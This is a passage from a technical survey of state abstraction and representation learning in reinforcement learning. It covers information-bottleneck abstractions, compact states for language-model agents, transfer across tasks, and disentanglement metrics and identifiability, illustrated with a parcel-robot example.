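Abel uses these ideas to ask how many abstract states an agent needs to perform about as well as an expert. The objective adds the number of abstract states to β times the value loss, averaged over the states the expert visits:

|S_φ| + β E[ V^E(s) − V^φ(s) ].

Here V^E is the value of the expert's policy and V^φ that of the best policy the abstraction can express. Abel's algorithm, DIBS (Deterministic Information Bottleneck for State abstraction), minimises a substitute,

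H(S_φ) + β E[ KL( π_E(· | s) ‖ π_φ(· | φ(s)) ) ],

which measures size in bits and performance by how closely the agent's action probabilities match the expert's.

Abel's proof that a low value of the substitute ensures a low value of the original has a gap, so the case for DIBS rests mainly on its results. The proof includes the reward lost when the agent departs from the expert now, but not the reward lost when the two agree now and differ later. Suppose an expert earns 1 at every step, with a discount factor of 0.99. The agent copies the expert, except that at each step it has a 1% chance of falling into a state that earns nothing forever. Abel's bound on the loss is less than a fifth of the maximum value, but the actual loss is about half of it.

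DIBS starts with random groups and repeats three steps:

1. Move each state s to the group g with the highest log ρ(g) − β KL( π_E(· | s) ‖ π(· | g) ), where ρ(g) is the share of time the expert spends in g.
2. Recompute these shares.
3. Set each group's policy to the average of the expert's policy over its states, weighted by how often the expert visits them.

The first term draws states into large groups, and the second keeps states apart if the expert acts differently in them.

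Abel tested DIBS in Four Rooms, an 11 × 11 grid in which the agent walks from the bottom-left corner to a reward of 1 in the top-right. The expert followed the optimal policy with 5% random actions. With β = 0, DIBS merged everything into one state and lost about 0.45 in value. Two states were enough to come close to the expert. At β = 1, DIBS found four groups, roughly one for each direction of movement, and almost matched the expert. Higher values of β, such as 20, produced many more states without improving the policy.

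At β = 1, DIBS had thus nearly rediscovered the best-action abstraction. That abstraction does not guarantee that Q-learning will find a good policy, but over 100 episodes Q-learning did best with the β = 1 groups and worse with coarser or finer ones. Over 1,000 episodes, Q-learning on the original grid overtook every abstraction, because the groups limit which policies the agent can learn.

DIBS's main limitation is that it needs an expert who has already solved the task. Abel also tried a version in which the agent's own behaviour determines how often each state occurs. It converged in every experiment and came close to the expert's value for β above 2, but Abel leaves open whether it always converges.

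### Refining the abstraction during learning

The method that Rosas proposes needs no expert. It compresses states and actions together, and measures distortion with a bisimulation metric extended to state-action pairs. The objective is

I(S̄; S) + λ I(Ā; S, A | S̄) + β × (average distortion),

where S̄ and Ā are the abstract state and action. The first two terms count the bits kept about states and about actions, and λ sets their relative price.

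Rosas splits the error in the agent's value estimates into two parts:

largest value error ≤ (learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ).

The learning error is how much the abstract values would still change if the agent updated them once more, and more planning reduces it. The abstraction error is how far a state can be from the states that represent it, with each action compared with its closest counterpart. Only a finer abstraction reduces this error. Rosas therefore has the agent start with a coarse abstraction and refine it by raising β once the two errors are about equal.

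Rosas tested this rule on three small problems: a version of Four Rooms with four possible goals; Taxi, where the agent picks up a passenger and drops them off; and DoorKey, where it must fetch a key to open a door. The table shows the effective number of state-action pairs, as a percentage of the original number, when the adaptive agent's policy first became optimal.

| Problem | Original pairs | Bisimulation | Homomorphism | Adaptive | Adaptive, states only | Adaptive, actions only |
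|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 1,664 | 100% | 95% | 32% | 37% | 86% |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 100% | 33% | 16% | 67% | 24% |
| DoorKey | 1,165 | 100% | 20% | 13% | 37% | 36% |

The adaptive percentage is the product of the last two columns. Exact bisimulation gave no reduction on any of the three problems. The adaptive method mainly reduced states in Four Rooms and actions in Taxi, where picking up and dropping off matter only in a few places. The comparison somewhat favors the adaptive method, because its effective size gives less weight to rarely used labels, while the exact methods count every group equally. The exact methods also preserve all values, whereas the adaptive agent only has to choose the right actions.

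These are planning experiments, in which Rosas gave the agent the exact transition probabilities and rewards. The switching rule used the average distortion, but the guarantee concerns the worst case. If all states have equal weight, the worst case can be as large as the average times the number of states, which is 501 in Taxi. A rare state could therefore be put in a bad group without triggering a refinement.

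### What does a language-model agent need to remember?

A language-model agent usually rereads its whole history of observations and actions before each step. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, replaced the history with a short state that a Python program updates:

new state = φ(old state, latest observation, last action).

A language model proposed and repaired the programs, and a genetic algorithm chose among them. A program qualified if the agent kept at least 90% of its original success rate on the training tasks and read fewer tokens (short pieces of text) than with the starting program. The agent, GPT-5.6 Luna, did not change. It could act differently as long as it still succeeded, which allows smaller states than requiring it to copy its original behaviour.

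The first six tasks below are household chores in the text game ALFWorld, and the last four are experiments in ScienceWorld. Success rates are averages over three runs on new instances.

| Task | Tokens per step: history → state | Success: history → state | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 281 → 82 | 99% → 96% | 278 |
| Look at object in light | 296 → 247 | 98% → 100% | 174 |
| Clean and place | 519 → 245 | 70% → 73% | 297 |
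| Heat and place | 555 → 172 | 78% → 85% | 428 |
| Cool and place | 561 → 167 | 75% → 73% | 358 |
| Place two objects | 430 → 402 | 92% → 89% | 10 |
| Lifespan | 260 → 136 | 86% → 92% | 283 |
| Forces | 394 → 412 | 64% → 69% | 18 |
| Classification | 395 → 169 | 44% → 46% | 210 |
| Genetics | 401 → 247 | 69% → 86% | 165 |

Overall success was 1.7 percentage points higher with the compact state, a difference well within the margin of error. On a longer navigation task, the state cut the average input by 95%, from 3,967 tokens to 218, because the history kept growing while the state did not.

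For placing two objects and for the forces experiments, the search found nothing better than a list of the last 40 steps. Episodes in the forces task end after 40 steps, so in that task the list is the whole history. These two programs are by far the shortest but reduce the text the least, so a short program does not imply a small state. The results don't prove that these tasks need the full history, since a longer search might find a compact state for them too.

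When the agent kept only the most recent steps, using about the same number of tokens, success was 10 points lower overall than with the learned state. The gap was largest in picking, heating and cooling. In genetics, recent steps did just as well.

Chittepu and colleagues hid parts of the state from the agent to find out which information mattered. Hiding the record of its progress lowered success by 36 points. In the cleaning task, hiding which objects were already clean cut success from 73% to 4%, because the agent kept cleaning the same object. Hiding the target had no measurable effect, since the task instructions already name it, so the learned states are compact but could be smaller.

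For the navigation task, the search used 8.6 million tokens plus 324 trial episodes, while the compact state saves about 1.8 million tokens per episode. Even if every trial had used as many tokens as an episode with the full history, the savings would offset the search after about 340 episodes. For a task that the agent performs only a few times, rereading the history uses fewer tokens.

### Who decides what counts as waste?

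Compression alone cannot select an abstraction, because the distortion measure determines what the agent may discard. *How many clusters?* makes this point about clustering, where the distortion function implicitly selects the relevant features. If the robot's distortion counted only mistakes about the lamp, the ideal abstraction would keep the lamp and drop the room and the parcel. It would have no distortion and carry 1 bit, but it would be useless for delivering parcels.

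With Tishby and colleagues' information bottleneck, someone still has to make a choice, but they choose Y instead of a distortion, which is easier to state. The smallest abstraction that keeps all the information about Y is the three-group one if Y is the best action, the lamp-blind one if Y is the optimal value, and the useless one above if Y is the lamp.

A better reply is to derive the distortion from the agent's rewards, as Rosas does. *Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) does this for an agent that is still learning how its environment works. The method compresses the agent's beliefs about the environment and measures distortion by how far a simplified model departs from value equivalence. It can look for the simplest model within a given loss or the best model within a given capacity.

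They illustrate the benefit with an agent that faces N problems at once, where problem n gives a reward of at most 1/n per step. A standard learning algorithm would try to learn all N. An agent that accepts a small loss can stop after the first few, because the rest add so little reward. This answers the objection for an agent with a known reward function. An agent that builds its abstraction before it has a task has no reward function to guide it, so its designer must choose what the abstraction should preserve.

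### Codes that only work as a whole

Another objection is that the most compact code may be hard to use. The optimal robot is equally often in its *grab*, *move* and *deliver* groups. Recording each group label separately takes 2 bits, so five labels take 10. Five labels together have 3⁵ = 243 combinations, which fit into 8 bits. That is 1.6 bits per label, close to the theoretical minimum of 1.58, but anyone who wants only the third label has to decode all five.

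According to *condensation and relevance*, the problem is that compression mixes all the information together. An agent that must answer many small questions may do better with a longer code that keeps the answers separate. In Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, a code is better the more efficiently it answers such questions.

The objection applies to how an agent stores its abstraction, not to which states it groups together, because the robot can use the same three groups with either code. But a bit count leaves out some of the work of using an abstraction. Chittepu and colleagues' programs avoid the problem by storing the location, the held object and the agent's progress in separate named fields. This takes more text than the shortest possible code, but the agent can look up one fact without decoding the rest.

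## Does the abstraction help on tasks it was not built for?

An abstraction is usually worth the effort of finding only if the agent reuses it. Transfer means using what an agent learned in some tasks (the source tasks) to do better in another (the target task).

### Measuring transfer

Walsh and colleagues measure transfer as a speedup ratio,

E[ T(target) ] / E[ T(target | sources) ],

where T is the time the agent needs to find an optimal policy, first from scratch and then with help from the source tasks. A ratio of 2 means that the agent needs half as long. If there are target tasks in which the abstraction hides the optimal policy, the expected time below the line is infinite and the ratio is 0, however much faster the agent learns everything else.

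Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, instead compare total reward over the course of learning. They also measure the jumpstart, which is the agent's advantage before it practises the new task, and the level at which its reward settles. They exclude the time spent on source tasks, on the grounds that each reuse spreads that time over more tasks. Other researchers count the samples an agent needs before its model is accurate, or check whether it can solve a new task without further learning.

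An abstraction can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, agents using Abel's compressed versions of Four Rooms learned faster than agents using the original grid over the first 100 episodes, but did worse over 1,000.

### When the lamp starts to matter

Suppose the parcel robot gets a second task, in which delivering earns 1 if the lamp is off and −1 if it is on. As before, the lamp never changes during an episode, and it is on in half of them. A robot at the dock with the parcel should deliver when the lamp is off and wait when it is on, which earns 0.5 on average.

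A robot that ignores the lamp has to behave the same way in both cases. It averages 0 whether it always delivers, always waits, or chooses at random. Practice doesn't help, because the robot receives rewards of 1 and −1 with no pattern it can detect. The lamp-blind abstraction, which lost nothing in the first task, now has a speedup ratio of 0.

Any abstraction that merges states can fail on some task, because for any two states it merges, one can write a reward function that gives the same action a reward of 1 in one state and −1 in the other. Only the identity abstraction, which merges no states, is safe for all possible tasks, so anyone who claims that an abstraction transfers needs to specify which tasks the claim covers.

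### Which details should the agent carry over?

Walsh and colleagues propose an algorithm called GATA (General Abstraction Transfer Algorithm) for tasks whose states consist of separate features, such as room, parcel and lamp. It draws source tasks at random from the distribution that the target will come from, and then:

1. solves each source task and builds an abstraction of it, using one of the five types described earlier;
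2. finds the features on which each abstraction depends;
3. keeps every feature that was relevant in at least one source task, and ignores the rest in the target.

The agent carries over only the list of features, not the values or policies it learned. This lets it learn from small problems and apply the result to large ones. In the earlier grid world, for example, an agent could train with 3 settings each for the colour and the counter, and learn that neither affects the best action or its value. It could then drop both features when each has 100 settings, which removes 9,999 of every 10,000 states.

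With enough source tasks, the four types of abstraction that guarantee optimal planning in a single task also guarantee it in the target task. The fifth type, which preserves only the best action, can still fail, as it does in the grid world. It happens to be safe in the parcel robot example because the best action depends on both the room and the parcel, so GATA keeps both features in full. This splits the problematic *move* group and restores the abstraction that ignores the lamp.

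Walsh and colleagues warn that the selected features may be insufficient if there are few source tasks or the target task is rare. Suppose 5% of the robot's tasks have the lamp penalty. With 20 source tasks, there is about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that none of them has it, in which case GATA would drop the lamp. The robot needs 59 source tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing the penalty at least once. GATA also needs features that can be dropped one at a time, and a robot that sees only pixels would first have to learn them.

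### Guarantees for most tasks

Abel's PAC state abstractions, introduced in *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, are less cautious. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory for guarantees that hold with high probability. In lifelong reinforcement learning, an agent faces a series of tasks drawn from a fixed but unknown distribution. A PAC abstraction merges two states if they satisfy a chosen condition, such as having equal optimal action values, in at least a fraction 1 − δ of tasks.

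To build one, the agent solves m sample tasks, counts how often each pair of states satisfies the condition, and merges the pairs that do so often enough. Abel proves that

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / ε²

tasks are sufficient, where ε is the permitted error in the estimated share. Abel's experiments set both δ and ε to 0.1, which requires 300 solved tasks.

If the same type of abstraction loses at most τ in a single task, the expected loss over the distribution is supposedly at most

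(1 − 3δ)τ + 3δVMax,

where VMax is the largest possible value. (The printed theorem multiplies the first term by an extra ε, which the proof does not support.) Even this bound is weak, since with δ = 0.1 it allows the agent to lose 30% of VMax. Abel says that the loss is likely to be lower in practice.

However, the proof covers only one pair of states at a time, and the loss can come from many pairs together. Suppose a warehouse has 1,000 docks, each job is a delivery to one of them, and the robot can drive between any two in a single step. While the robot holds the parcel, any two docks have the same optimal action values in 99.8% of jobs, all except the jobs for those two docks. The robot can therefore merge all 1,000 docks with δ = 0.002. With a discount factor of 0.9, VMax is 10, so the bound on expected loss is 0.06. But after merging the docks, the robot can't tell whether it has arrived.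 Even if it chooses randomly between driving and delivering with the best probabilities, it loses about 0.16 in nearly every job.

PAC abstractions also allow rare failures by design. If 5% of tasks have the lamp penalty and δ is 0.1, the robot should ignore the lamp, however many tasks it has seen. At the dock with the parcel, it loses only 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 on average, but all the loss falls on the tasks in which the lamp matters. GATA would keep the lamp after a single such task. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review of the field, notes that the PAC guarantee holds only in tabular settings, where the agent can list its states individually.

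### Fewer states do not always mean faster learning

An abstraction can preserve a good policy in every task and still make that policy harder to find. Abel shows this with R-Max, an algorithm that explores by assuming actions it has not tried enough are highly rewarding. Without abstraction, R-Max provably makes only a limited number of mistakes.

In one example, three states are arranged in a row. Staying in either of the first two earns 0.001, and staying in the third earns the maximum reward. The abstraction merges the first two. R-Max starts in the first state and tries *left*, *right* and *stay* in turn. *Left* does nothing, *right* takes it to the second state and *stay* keeps it there. The next *left* takes it back to the first state, and the cycle repeats. To reach the third state it would have to go right twice in a row, which it never does while it is collecting data. It eventually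 treats the third state as unreachable and earns only 0.001 per step.

Experiments in *Toward Good Abstractions for Lifelong Learning* (Abel, Arumugam and colleagues, 2017) suggest that the problem also occurs outside contrived cases. State abstraction consistently sped up learning in only one domain, Upworld, a simple open grid with the goal somewhere in the top row. It brought no improvement in Four Rooms, where the goal moved between tasks. Abel and colleagues explain that the agent spends most of its steps inside a single abstract state, so it still has to explore at length, and any reward it receives is spread over all the merged states.

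They then added options that move the agent from one abstract state to another. The options helped on their own in Four Rooms and Taxi, and combining them with state abstraction worked best. The researchers computed both the options and the state abstraction in advance, so the results do not include the work of discovering them.

Abel later found a second domain where state abstraction alone helps. In a version of Four Rooms, the agent can also paint the whole grid one of four colours, which has no effect on anything else. PAC abstractions improved learning there on average over 100 tasks. In a plain Four Rooms grid, they reduced about 200 states to about 150 and left learning almost unchanged. A hand-made abstraction with one state per room, which looks sensible to a person, ruined learning. The gains came mainly from removing details irrelevant to every task, and plain Four Rooms has few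 of those.

### Reach against optimality

A coarser abstraction lets an agent apply what it learns in more places, but it limits which policies the agent can follow. The parcel robot has three actions, so it has 3⁸ = 6,561 deterministic policies if it distinguishes all eight states. Ignoring the lamp leaves 3⁴ = 81. Grouping states by their best action gives three groups and leaves 3³ = 27. Merging more states never adds a policy, so the set of tasks the robot can solve optimally can only shrink or stay the same.

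In research from 2018 to 2021, Vereecken and colleagues describe this tradeoff with two quantities. The transfer cover is the set of states in the target task whose abstract state also occurs in the source task, so the agent already has a policy for them. The transfer value is how good a policy the abstraction allows. They prove that if one abstraction has a strictly higher transfer value than another, it must separate some pair of states that the other merges. Coarsening sometimes doesn't lower the transfer value, as when the first task's robot leaves the lamp out of its abstraction, but they argue that outside trivial cases no abstraction maximises both quantities.

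Their own abstraction describes each state by its future outcomes. An outcome is an event that can affect reward, such as picking up a key, and a task's reward is a weighted sum of outcomes. Two states match, even across tasks, if every sequence of actions leads to the same expected outcomes from both.

For the parcel robot, the outcomes could be "delivered" and "delivered with the lamp on", with weights of 1 and 0 in the first task and 1 and −2 in the second. Because the second outcome is listed, the robot keeps the lamp in its abstraction even in the first task, where the lamp doesn't affect reward. The robot would have to learn a new policy for the second task, but its abstraction would let it express the right one. If the designer had listed only "delivered", the abstraction would have dropped the lamp.

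Vereecken and colleagues prove that transfer is optimal throughout the cover if the weights stay the same and the tasks are "plannable", meaning that a sequence of actions fixed in advance can do as well as a policy that reacts to each state. Suppose instead that a corridor leads at random to one of two hatches, which open with different buttons and each give a reward of 2. A fixed sequence presses the right button half the time, for an expected reward of 1, whereas an agent that looks first always gets 2. Expected outcomes don't distinguish this corridor from one that always gives 1, so the agent may carry over a policy that avoids it.

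To see how much the tasks in a domain overlap, Vereecken and colleagues generated all 660 versions of a six-cell grid with one goal and up to two obstacles. The tasks had 2,544 states in total but only 370 distinct abstract states. Looking three steps ahead instead of six reduced these to 217 but sacrificed optimality. Most of the merging, however, came from tasks that differed only in where the agent starts.

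They avoid part of the tradeoff by giving the short-sighted abstraction only to the agent's skills. A top-level policy still uses the full state to choose when each skill runs. In Craftworld, where the agent gathers materials and makes a hammer, skills learned from 99 tasks sped up learning on the one remaining task. Looking three steps ahead worked best. Looking four ahead was worse, probably because the extra detail required more demonstrations.

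In Lightworld, which has rooms with keys and locks, the skills did not help in two-room tasks but helped more as the tasks got larger. Skills learned only in two-room tasks did almost as well in tasks with three to five rooms as skills learned in tasks of the same size. They also beat skills based on a hand-designed set of sensors. But the agent had an oracle that predicted outcomes perfectly, so the experiments do not show how well it would do if it had to learn to predict them.

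### Symbols that travel with the agent

Symbols for planning often fail to transfer because they refer to positions on a map. If a robot's symbol for "can open the door" is defined by coordinates, it is useless in a building where the door is elsewhere. *Learning Portable Representations for High-Level Planning* (James, Rosman and Konidaris) therefore defines symbols by what the agent senses around it, such as "there is a door in front of me".

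These symbols carry over to new tasks but are not enough for planning. In one example, a robot moves around a building and learns to recognise a dead end, a junction with a window and a junction with a wall. From a dead end, the skill *inward* appears to lead to each type of junction with probability 0.5. In fact, each dead end always leads to the same type of junction, but the robot can't tell which dead end it is in because they all look the same.

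James and colleagues solve this by adding a number to each symbol, as in *dead-end(3)*. The robot finds the numbers by grouping its experiences in the current building according to where each skill took it, then counts which numbers lead to which. James and colleagues prove that the portable symbols and these numbers, together with a description of the goal in map coordinates, are enough to calculate the probability that any plan will work. The robot reuses the general rules in each new building and only has to relearn the numbers.

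One experiment used ten tasks in each of two domains and measured how many samples the agent needed before its model gave correct two-skill plans an average probability above 0.75. In the domain where a rod has to get past blocks on a track, the number fell from about 600 to 330 after two tasks. In the Treasure Game, it fell from 1,600 to 900 after four levels and to about 700 after seven. An agent that learned map-based symbols had to start again on each task. The savings were limited because the agent explored at random and still had to visit every relevant part of each new level.

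### Reusing concepts across games

*Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (Ahmed, Irie and colleagues, 2026) tests transfer between different games. Its agent, TheoryCoder-2, uses GPT-4o to write abstract actions such as "move to" and "unlock", with their preconditions and effects. The agent also writes a program that predicts what each basic move does. A planner finds a sequence of abstract actions, and a search using the program's predictions finds the basic moves that carry out each abstract action. The agent keeps its abstractions in a library and adds new ones only when a new game requires them.

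The table shows how many thousands of language-model tokens each agent used. "From scratch" is TheoryCoder-2 with its library emptied before each level. "Direct" is the reasoning model o4-mini choosing basic moves without a planner. LLM + P writes a new planning problem for each level, and WorldCoder learns a program for the basic moves but no abstract actions.

| Levels | TheoryCoder-2 | From scratch | Direct | LLM + P | WorldCoder |
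|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth, Maze, Sokoban | 48 | 51 | 11 | 79 | 132 |
| BabyAI: pick up a key; unlock a door | 42 | 42 | 8 | 71 | 116 |
| BabyAI: three levels that combine both | 7 | 135 | 121 | 156 | 360 |
| MiniHack: first level | 5 | 5 | 1 | 13 | 8 |
| MiniHack: next three levels | 0 | 16 | 12 | 73 | 0 |
| MiniHack: kill an enemy with a wand | 19 | 19 | 4 | 52 | 62 |

Reuse made the biggest difference in the combined BabyAI levels, where it cut TheoryCoder-2's token use by about 95% compared with starting from scratch. No agent solved the second of these levels, and only TheoryCoder-2 solved both of the others. In three MiniHack levels, TheoryCoder-2 needed no tokens because its existing abstractions and program were sufficient. WorldCoder also needed no tokens in those levels, so abstract actions were not essential there.

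Overall, TheoryCoder-2 used about 122,000 tokens and the direct approach about 157,000. Without the three combined levels, TheoryCoder-2 would have used about 115,000 and the direct approach about 36,000, so learning abstractions saves tokens only if enough later levels need them. The comparison also depends on the models, and both GPT-4o and o4-mini are now old.

### When the test tasks resemble the training tasks

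Ahmed and colleagues grouped the games by similarity and ordered them by difficulty, so the combined levels required exactly the two abilities the agent had just learned. The wand level required a new ability, and the library saved nothing there. GPT-4o could write adequate abstractions for all these games after seeing only the starting position, but Ahmed and colleagues expect less familiar environments to require learning by trial and error. The agent's success may therefore partly reflect what the language model already knew about such games.

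The other experiments have similar limits. All the Craftworld tasks involve making the same hammer, and the Treasure Game levels rearrange the same doors, ladders and keys. Going from two rooms to five is a harder test because the target tasks are longer than any the agent has seen, but they still contain no new kinds of object.

A high score on such tests is good evidence that an abstraction will work on more tasks of the same kind, but much weaker evidence that the details it dropped will never matter. If 5% of tasks have the lamp penalty, a set of 20 random test tasks has the same 36% chance of containing none, and the robot that ignores the lamp would then get a perfect score. If the penalty first appears after testing, even a much larger test set drawn from the old distribution would not reveal the problem.

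A more direct test is to write tasks that depend on details the abstraction ignores. For the parcel robot, one task with a lamp penalty is enough. In a real warehouse with thousands of lamps and labels, the tester would first have to find out which ones the robot had learned to ignore, then judge which of those might plausibly matter one day.

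## Does the abstraction separate independent factors?

A representation is disentangled if separate parts of it correspond to separate factors of variation in the world. Disentanglement depends on how the agent encodes the information it keeps, whereas most of the tests so far depend on which states an abstraction merges. Two agents can therefore merge exactly the same states and still differ in how disentangled their representations are.

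Suppose the parcel robot describes its state with three bits. In a plain code, they show whether the robot is at the dock, whether it holds the parcel and whether the lamp is on. An XOR code replaces the first bit with the "exclusive or" (XOR) of the first and third, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The first and third bits of the XOR code together show whether the robot is at the dock, so both codes distinguish all eight states and support the same plans. But no single bit of the XOR code shows whether the robot is at the dock, and switching the lamp changes two bits.

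This matters if the agent simplifies its description by dropping one feature at a time, as GATA does. GATA can drop the lamp from the plain code, but it has to keep everything in the XOR code, because the robot needs the lamp bit to work out which room it is in.

### Scoring a code

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, propose the mutual information gap (MIG). It measures how far the most informative coordinate for each factor is ahead of the runner-up:

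MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [ I(z₁; vₖ) − I(z₂; vₖ) ] / H(vₖ),

where K is the number of true factors, vₖ is one of them, and z₁ and z₂ are the two coordinates that carry the most information about it.

If the robot's eight states are equally likely, the plain code scores 1. In the XOR code, the parcel and the lamp each have a gap of 1. The room has a gap of 0, because each bit alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in either room. The XOR code therefore scores 2/3, the average of the three gaps.

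Eastwood and Williams proposed three separate scores in 2018, for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI). Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, set out the calculation:

1. Train a probe, a small predictor that tries to recover each factor from the code.
2. Record Rᵢⱼ, the relative importance of coordinate i for predicting factor j. The importances for each factor add up to 1.
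3. For each coordinate, turn its row of importances into shares Pᵢⱼ that add up to 1, and compute Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ. This is 1 if the coordinate matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all. Disentanglement D is the average, weighted by each coordinate's total importance.
4. Do the same for each factor's column, with the number of coordinates as the base of the logarithm. The plain average is completeness C, which is 1 if every factor needs only one coordinate.
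5. Informativeness I is 1 minus the probe's average prediction error.

In the XOR code, the first and third bits each have an importance of ½ for the room. The third bit also has an importance of 1 for the lamp, so its shares are ⅓ and ⅔ and its disentanglement score is about 0.42. The other two bits each score 1. The third bit carries half of the total importance, so D = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.71. The completeness score is 0.37 for the room and 1 for each of the other two factors, which averages to 0.79.

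The table adds a third code, which numbers the eight states from 1 to 8 in one coordinate and leaves two coordinates blank.

| Code | MIG | D | C | I (flexible probe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 1 |
| Single number | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

MIG gives the single number a perfect score because it does not penalise a coordinate for holding several factors. *FAVAE* (2019) describes the same problem in trained models, where strong compression can put all the factors into one variable and raise the MIG.

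Informativeness depends on the probe. A linear probe cannot compute XOR, so it predicts the room from the XOR code no better than chance, and informativeness falls to 2/3. Eastwood and colleagues therefore add a score called explicitness, based on how the error falls as the probe becomes more powerful. Explicitness is 1 if the simplest probe does as well as any other, and 0 if the error falls in a straight line from the level of a blind guess to zero. With two probes, one linear and one able to compute XOR, the plain code scores 1 and the XOR code scores 2/3.

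Eastwood and colleagues also prove that if D, C and I are all 1, and there are as many coordinates as factors, each coordinate is one of the true factors with its values relabelled. The proof needs an importance measure that is zero only for coordinates the probe ignores. But computing these scores requires a list of the true factors, and the XOR code would score perfectly if that list contained "room XOR lamp" instead of the room.

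### Factors as what transformations change

*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) defines factors by the transformations that change them. Its example is an object that can move around a grid and change colour. The object's horizontal position, vertical position and colour can each change without affecting the other two. These transformations form a group G, meaning that any two can be combined and each can be undone. G splits into subgroups for horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes.

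Let f be the function that turns a world state w into its representation. It is disentangled with respect to a split G = G₁ × … × Gₙ if

- every transformation g has a counterpart that acts on representations, so that f(g·w) = g·f(w), and
- the representation splits into parts Z₁, …, Zₙ, where only transformations from Gᵢ change part Zᵢ.

A part may have several coordinates, so a colour can take up three numbers without penalty. The definition also rules out some separations that sound reasonable, such as giving each axis of rotation its own part. Rotating an object about one axis and then another gives a different result from rotating in the opposite order. The group of rotations therefore does not split into one subgroup per axis, and a single part has to represent all rotations.

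For the robot, the obvious transformations are flipping the room, flipping whether it holds the parcel, and flipping the lamp. The XOR code is not disentangled with respect to this split, because flipping the lamp changes both its first and third bits. But the same group also splits into flipping the room, flipping the parcel, and flipping the room and lamp together. Flipping the room and lamp together leaves "room XOR lamp" unchanged and flips only the third bit, so the XOR code is disentangled with respect to this second split.

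Higgins and colleagues accept that a group can split in several ways. They assume that the world has a natural split and expect agents to discover it by acting, but leave the method to future work. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) also argues that learning such a representation requires interaction. The parcel robot's actions would help only a little. *Move* flips the room, but no action undoes *grab*, and the robot cannot switch the lamp on or off.

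### Why snapshots are not enough

An agent that only observes may be unable to tell independent factors from mixtures of them. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove that for two or more independent factors with continuous values, infinitely many invertible functions mix the factors completely but leave their joint distribution unchanged. Complete mixing means that changing any one factor changes every coordinate of the result.

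Such a function can stretch each factor so that it follows a standard bell curve, rotate the factors together, and then undo the stretching. Rotation doesn't change the joint distribution of independent factors that follow standard bell curves, so the mixed coordinates have the same distribution as the original factors.

Suppose a method finds the true factors z from images. A second model could use the mixed factors f(z), undo the mixing and draw the same images. Both models predict exactly the same data, so the data give no reason to prefer the first. Under the theorem, disentanglement can succeed only with assumptions about both the models and the data.

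The XOR code is a small discrete analogue of the theorem. When all eight states are equally likely, its three bits behave like three independent fair coins, just as the plain bits do. But if the robot spent 70% of its time in the store and the lamp was on half the time, "room XOR lamp" would depend on the lamp, and a search for independent bits would reject the XOR code. Uneven distributions would not solve the problem for continuous factors, which the theorem covers.

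Locatello and colleagues also tested whether existing methods succeed in practice. For the extended version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), they trained more than 14,000 models on eight sets of images with known factors, such as an object's shape, size and position. They used six methods, all variational autoencoders, which compress each image into a few numbers (ten in this study) and reconstruct the image from them. Each method had its own penalty to encourage disentanglement, and the researchers trained each method at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds per strength.

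The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed explained the rest. Without labels, the researchers found no reliable way to tell a good run from a bad one. A method and penalty strength chosen by score did at least as well as a randomly chosen pair 81.9% of the time on a new seed with the same images and measure. This fell to 59.6% on different images, and to 52.7% when the measure also changed.

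Except for Modularity and, in part, IRS, the seven measures gave rankings of the models that correlated strongly on three of the image sets and mildly on the others. But the measures are not interchangeable. Two models looked about equally disentangled to the researchers, yet the first scored higher on MIG (0.66 to 0.33) and the second scored higher on DCI disentanglement (0.94 to 0.77).

Representations with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably make later learning more efficient. Locatello and colleagues trained classifiers to recover the factors from each representation, and divided the classifiers' accuracy after 100 examples by their accuracy after 10,000. Disentangled representations had a clear advantage on this ratio only with one type of classifier on one image set, and some advantage on a second set. This is limited evidence against disentanglement, because few of the models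 were well disentangled and the only later task was recovering the factors.

### Learning from interventions and actions

The theorem applies to an observer who sees unrelated snapshots. Causal representation learning uses richer data to try to recover latent factors and, often, the causal links between them. Its central results are identifiability theorems, which give conditions under which every model that fits the data has the same factors, apart from their order and the labels of their values.

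Interventions, which change some factors from outside, are one source of richer data. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) reviews theorems for many kinds of interventional data, including interventions on unknown factors and pairs of observations from before and after a change. Switching the lamp, for example, changes one bit of the plain code and two bits of the XOR code. But moving the robot and switching the lamp together changes two bits of the plain code and only one of the XOR code, so the learner also has to assume that interventions usually affect few factors.

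Learners may need few types of intervention to separate many factors. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) describes BISCUIT, which learns from videos of an agent interacting with its surroundings and requires each factor to be affected by a different set of actions. For n factors, the minimum is ⌊log₂ n⌋ + 2 actions, so 11 can be enough for 1,000 factors. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, prove that a logarithmic number of interventions is also enough with a finite amount of data, even if each one affects several unknown factors. Their result applies when the observations mix the factors linearly. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) notes that with less suitable interventions, a learner can usually identify only a class of equivalent representations.

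An agent can also use its own actions as interventions. Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025), in *From Pixels to Factors*, give the example of a desk lamp with one switch for power and another for colour. Comparing what happens after pressing a switch with what happens after doing nothing isolates the property that the switch controls. For an action a, a do-nothing action a₀ and images x and x′ before and after, their method estimates

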